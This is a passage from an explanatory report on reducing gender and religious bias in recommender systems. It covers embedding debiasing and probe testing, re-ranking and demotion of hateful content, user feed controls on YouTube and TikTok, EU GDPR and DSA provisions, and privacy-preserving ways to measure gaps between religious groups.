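| Films, 6,040 users | Ordinary | 70.7% | 0.621 |
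| Films, 6,040 users | Adversarial | 57.2% | 0.593 |
| Music, 19,972 users | Ordinary | 71.7% | 0.211 |
| Music, 19,972 users | Adversarial | 60.9% | 0.206 |

Adversarial training removed about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing for films and half for music. Recommendation quality fell by 4.5% for films and 2.4% for music, but adversarial training may not have caused the drop. The researchers had taken the ordinary model from the point in training where it performed best. When they trained it for as long as the adversarial model, the two had about the same quality.

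The new probes consistently recovered more than the adversary had during training, so an engineer who looked only at the adversary's score would underestimate how much information about gender the embedding contained.

Whether a removal method appears to work can depend on the type of probe. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods with a neural network and with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. One method adjusts finished embeddings to make individual users harder to tell apart. On a small film dataset, it reduced the neural network's accuracy from 66% to 50%, apparently a perfect result, but raised XGBoost's accuracy from 65% to 99%. The paper doesn't explain the increase. The adjustment may have added a small, regular pattern to the embeddings that decision trees detect easily.

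Adversarial training gave mixed results in the same experiments. With one recommender, it reduced both probes' accuracy to near chance on a larger film dataset but increased it on the small one. With another recommender on music data, it took about 53 hours, compared with 49 seconds for a method that adjusts finished embeddings.

A removal method also fails if accuracy falls far below 50%. After one of the methods, XGBoost was right only 38% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made it right 62% of the time.

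When a platform tries to hide both gender and religion, removing the second attribute can bring back the first. Yu and colleagues therefore make a separate cleaned embedding for each attribute and combine them in a weighted sum, choosing the weights so that the sum reveals as little as possible about any of the attributes.

Similar methods now exist for recommenders built on language models. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) reports an average leakage gap of 0.17% on film data after removing gender, age and occupation together. The paper says its method removes "linearly recoverable bias", so engineers should also try probes that detect nonlinear patterns. They should check more than one part of the model, as Lu and colleagues did by taking internal representations from four depths.

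The complaint is about what people see, so preventing a probe from recovering gender is not the final goal. If an embedding contained no information about gender, and the recommender used nothing else about the user, women and men would get the same mix of content on average. Removing all gender information therefore enforces equal average exposure, even to baking and football, where the difference may reflect what people want. Ganhör and colleagues measured gender recovery and average quality, but not how far women's and men's lists converged. Anyone using the method should measure that convergence directly and report quality separately for users with typical and atypical tastes.

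### Re-ranking the finished list

Re-ranking changes the list a model produces without changing the model itself. It can limit any content the platform can label, whether the model recommended it because of a gender field, a watch history or something else.

Suppose a platform allows at most two videos about personal appearance in any list of five. It has seven candidate videos for a teenage girl, each scored by the estimated probability that she would enjoy it.

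| Video | Subject | Score | Original position | Position with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Appearance | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Appearance | 0.86 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Appearance | 0.80 | 3 | Left out |
| D | Sport | 0.70 | 4 | 3 |
| E | Appearance | 0.64 | 5 | Left out |
| F | Science | 0.60 | Left out | 4 |
| G | News | 0.50 | Left out | 5 |

The system goes through the videos from highest score to lowest and skips every appearance video after the second. Adding up the scores shows that she would enjoy 3.90 of the original five videos on average, and 3.56 of the new ones.

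If every girl's list had four appearance videos and every boy's had one, a limit of two per list would reduce the gap from three videos to one without using anyone's gender. Closing the gap would take either a stricter limit for everyone or a rule that depends on gender. A gender-based rule could give a girl and a boy with identical histories different lists, and users could then object to being treated differently because of their gender.

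Re-ranking can work only with the candidates it receives. If the earlier search supplied only appearance videos, a system that limits such videos would have to break the limit or leave places empty. Re-ranking also relies on labels, so a diet video labelled "cooking" would not count towards the limit. To test the remedy, people should label a sample of the re-ranked lists without using the platform's categories. They should repeat the test after a few weeks, because users will have built up different histories by then.

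### Demoting hateful content for everyone

For hateful content, a platform can lower the score of each video according to how likely it is to be hateful:

new score = old score × (1 − w × probability that the video is hateful)

The constant w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 0.8, the score of a video with a 90% probability of being hateful drops from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.28 ≈ 0.22. The calculation uses no information about the viewer, so the platform doesn't need to know anyone's religion.

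If demotion halved the hateful share for both the male and the female Sunni accounts in the Arabic YouTube audit, the gap would shrink from 4.6 percentage points to 2.3, but the relative risk would still be 1.16. An auditor who reported only relative risk would find no improvement, although both groups would see half as much hateful content.

The main drawback is that the platform will also demote harmless videos. Suppose 300 of 1,000 recommended videos are hateful, and the platform's classifier is as accurate as the one in the Arabic audit was on search videos. It would catch about 213 of the hateful videos and wrongly flag about 140 of the 700 harmless ones. If the platform removed every flagged video, about 13% of the remaining videos would be hateful.

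These mistakes may not affect all faiths equally. If hostile comments lead the classifier to flag harmless videos about a minority, the remedy will hide videos about the group it was meant to protect. The platform can check for this by comparing error rates for videos about different religions. That requires labelling videos by religion, which is much less sensitive than labelling users.

### What users can do themselves

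In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested YouTube's controls in August 2022. They had 140 test accounts each watch 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, the political left, the political right, or antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion). Each account then repeated one action 40 times to try to remove the topic. The table shows antitheism's share of homepage recommendations for the antitheism accounts before and after the action, and the average relative change across all four topics.

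| Action | Antitheism before | Antitheism after | Average change, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" | 42% | 2% | −88% |
| Delete videos from watch history | 32% | 24% | −77% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | 44% | 22% | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | 30% | 10% | −45% |
| Watch neutral news | 34% | 22% | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | 42% | 14% | −30% |
| Do nothing | 32% | 38% | +32% |

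Each antitheism figure comes from 50 recommendations to five accounts, so small differences between the actions mean little. Deleting history worked well on average but did not significantly reduce antitheism. None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video.

Many people don't know about the best option, YouTube's "Not interested" button. In a survey that Liu and colleagues adjusted to represent adult YouTube users in the United States, 44% were unaware of it.

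On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found that cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from that of a new account. When accounts that had skipped a topic started watching it again, the topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. For accounts that had used the "Not Interested" button, it returned in two runs for cooking, two for fitness and one for sports betting.

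These controls act on a user's history but don't change any gender the user stated or the platform inferred. A woman can remove beauty videos from her own feed, but the platform may keep recommending them to other women. She also has to see an unwanted video before she can reject it. Neither study tested whether the controls work equally well for women and men. An auditor could give female and male accounts the same history, reject the same topic on each, and compare how quickly it disappears from their feeds.

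A feed without profiling goes further, because it ignores both personal history and gender. It might rank videos by date or local popularity, so people in the same place would see much the same content. But users lose recommendations suited to their interests, and a member of a religious minority may be shown mostly what the majority likes. This remedy is easy to test, because accounts with very different histories should receive feeds as similar as those of identical accounts.

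### European rules in December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, treats religious belief, but not gender, as sensitive data. Companies may process sensitive data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, information that a company infers can also be sensitive under the current rules. A platform that labels someone as Muslim because of the sermons they watch is therefore probably handling sensitive data. It is less clear how the rule applies to an embedding that contains some information about a person's religion but no label.

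Proposed reforms could weaken this protection. Digital Watch describes a draft that would have protected only information that "directly reveals" a characteristic, such as the statement "I am Muslim". The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects to a proposed exception that would let sensitive data stay in AI systems where removing it would be disproportionate. Companies could try to use such an exception for embeddings, since information about religion is hard to remove from them.

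The reforms are still being negotiated, so the existing rules apply. The member states' governments agreed their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. Keeping that definition would not settle which personal data should count as sensitive.

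The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, with the strictest duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five of its provisions matter most here:

- Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to non-discrimination and risks of gender-based violence.
- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling.
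- Article 26(3) bans advertisements targeted through profiling with sensitive data, such as religion.
- Article 28(2) bans advertisements based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.
- Article 40 gives researchers who study systemic risks access to public data, and lets vetted researchers request internal data.

None of these provisions sets a maximum gap between groups. The two bans cover only advertisements, so Article 26(3) does not stop a platform from using a person's inferred religion to choose ordinary videos, although the GDPR may prohibit this.

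*The DSA's Blind Spot* shows how much a narrow definition of advertising can leave out. Under the DSA, a video is an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so a video that a brand pays an influencer to make does not count. In December 2025, the researchers ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each with a minor and an adult interested in beauty, fitness or gaming.

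The minors' accounts received 28 advertisements of the kind the law covers, and four of them matched the account's interest. The accounts also received 237 other commercial videos, most without a disclosure label, and 217 of these matched the account's interest. For the girl interested in beauty, 92% of the other commercial videos were about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two minors.

The researchers conclude that TikTok formally complies with the ban, though 28 advertisements are too few to rule out some profiling. The evidence on the other commercial videos is much stronger, since the difference was more than 80 points for all three minors. TikTok may simply be recommending them as it would any other video that suits a user's interests. Young users still get personalised marketing, which is what the ban was meant to prevent. A ban on using gender in advertising could fail in the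 same way if brands reached women through ordinary recommendations.

The researchers also argue that Article 40(12) allows them to break TikTok's rules against automated accounts. It covers access to publicly available data and does not mention test accounts, so an auditor should get legal advice before relying on it.

### Measuring religious gaps without recording everyone's religion

Checking whether recommendations differ by religion requires data on users' religions, which is risky to collect. According to Digital Policy Alert, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 to amend the AI Act so that companies can process sensitive data to detect bias, and the European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57. Collecting this data is still risky even when it is legal, so methods that need less of it remain preferable.

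Test accounts avoid the problem but cannot show what real believers see on average. Volunteers can show this if they share their feeds and tell the researchers, but not the platform, their religion. However, the people in the most danger may be the least willing to take part.

Facebook did not report the race of the people an advertisement reached, so Sapiezynski and colleagues used public North Carolina voter records, which list race. Facebook estimated that it could reach 81,000 people from a large list of white voters. One audience had an estimated reach of 397,000, which dropped to 360,000 when the researchers excluded everyone on the list. The audience therefore contained about 37,000 of the 81,000 white voters, or 46%. They repeated this with a list of Black voters and found that a Special Ad audience built from Black voters included 62% of the Black list and 12% of the white one.

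The method needs a list of people whose religion is known. Uploading the list would give the platform information it is not supposed to have, and researchers would need the consent of everyone listed.

Volunteers can also protect themselves by adding errors to their answers, a technique called randomised response. Suppose a study compares two religious groups of equal size. A random draw, which only the participant sees, tells each person to give their true religion with a probability of 75% and the other one with a probability of 25%. Nobody can tell from an answer what a particular person believes, but the researchers can still estimate the gap:

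gap between reported groups = (0.75 − 0.25) × true gap

If one group really sees 4 points more hateful content, the reported groups will differ by about 2 points, so the researchers double the result. They also need about four times as many participants, because the difference they have to detect is half as large.
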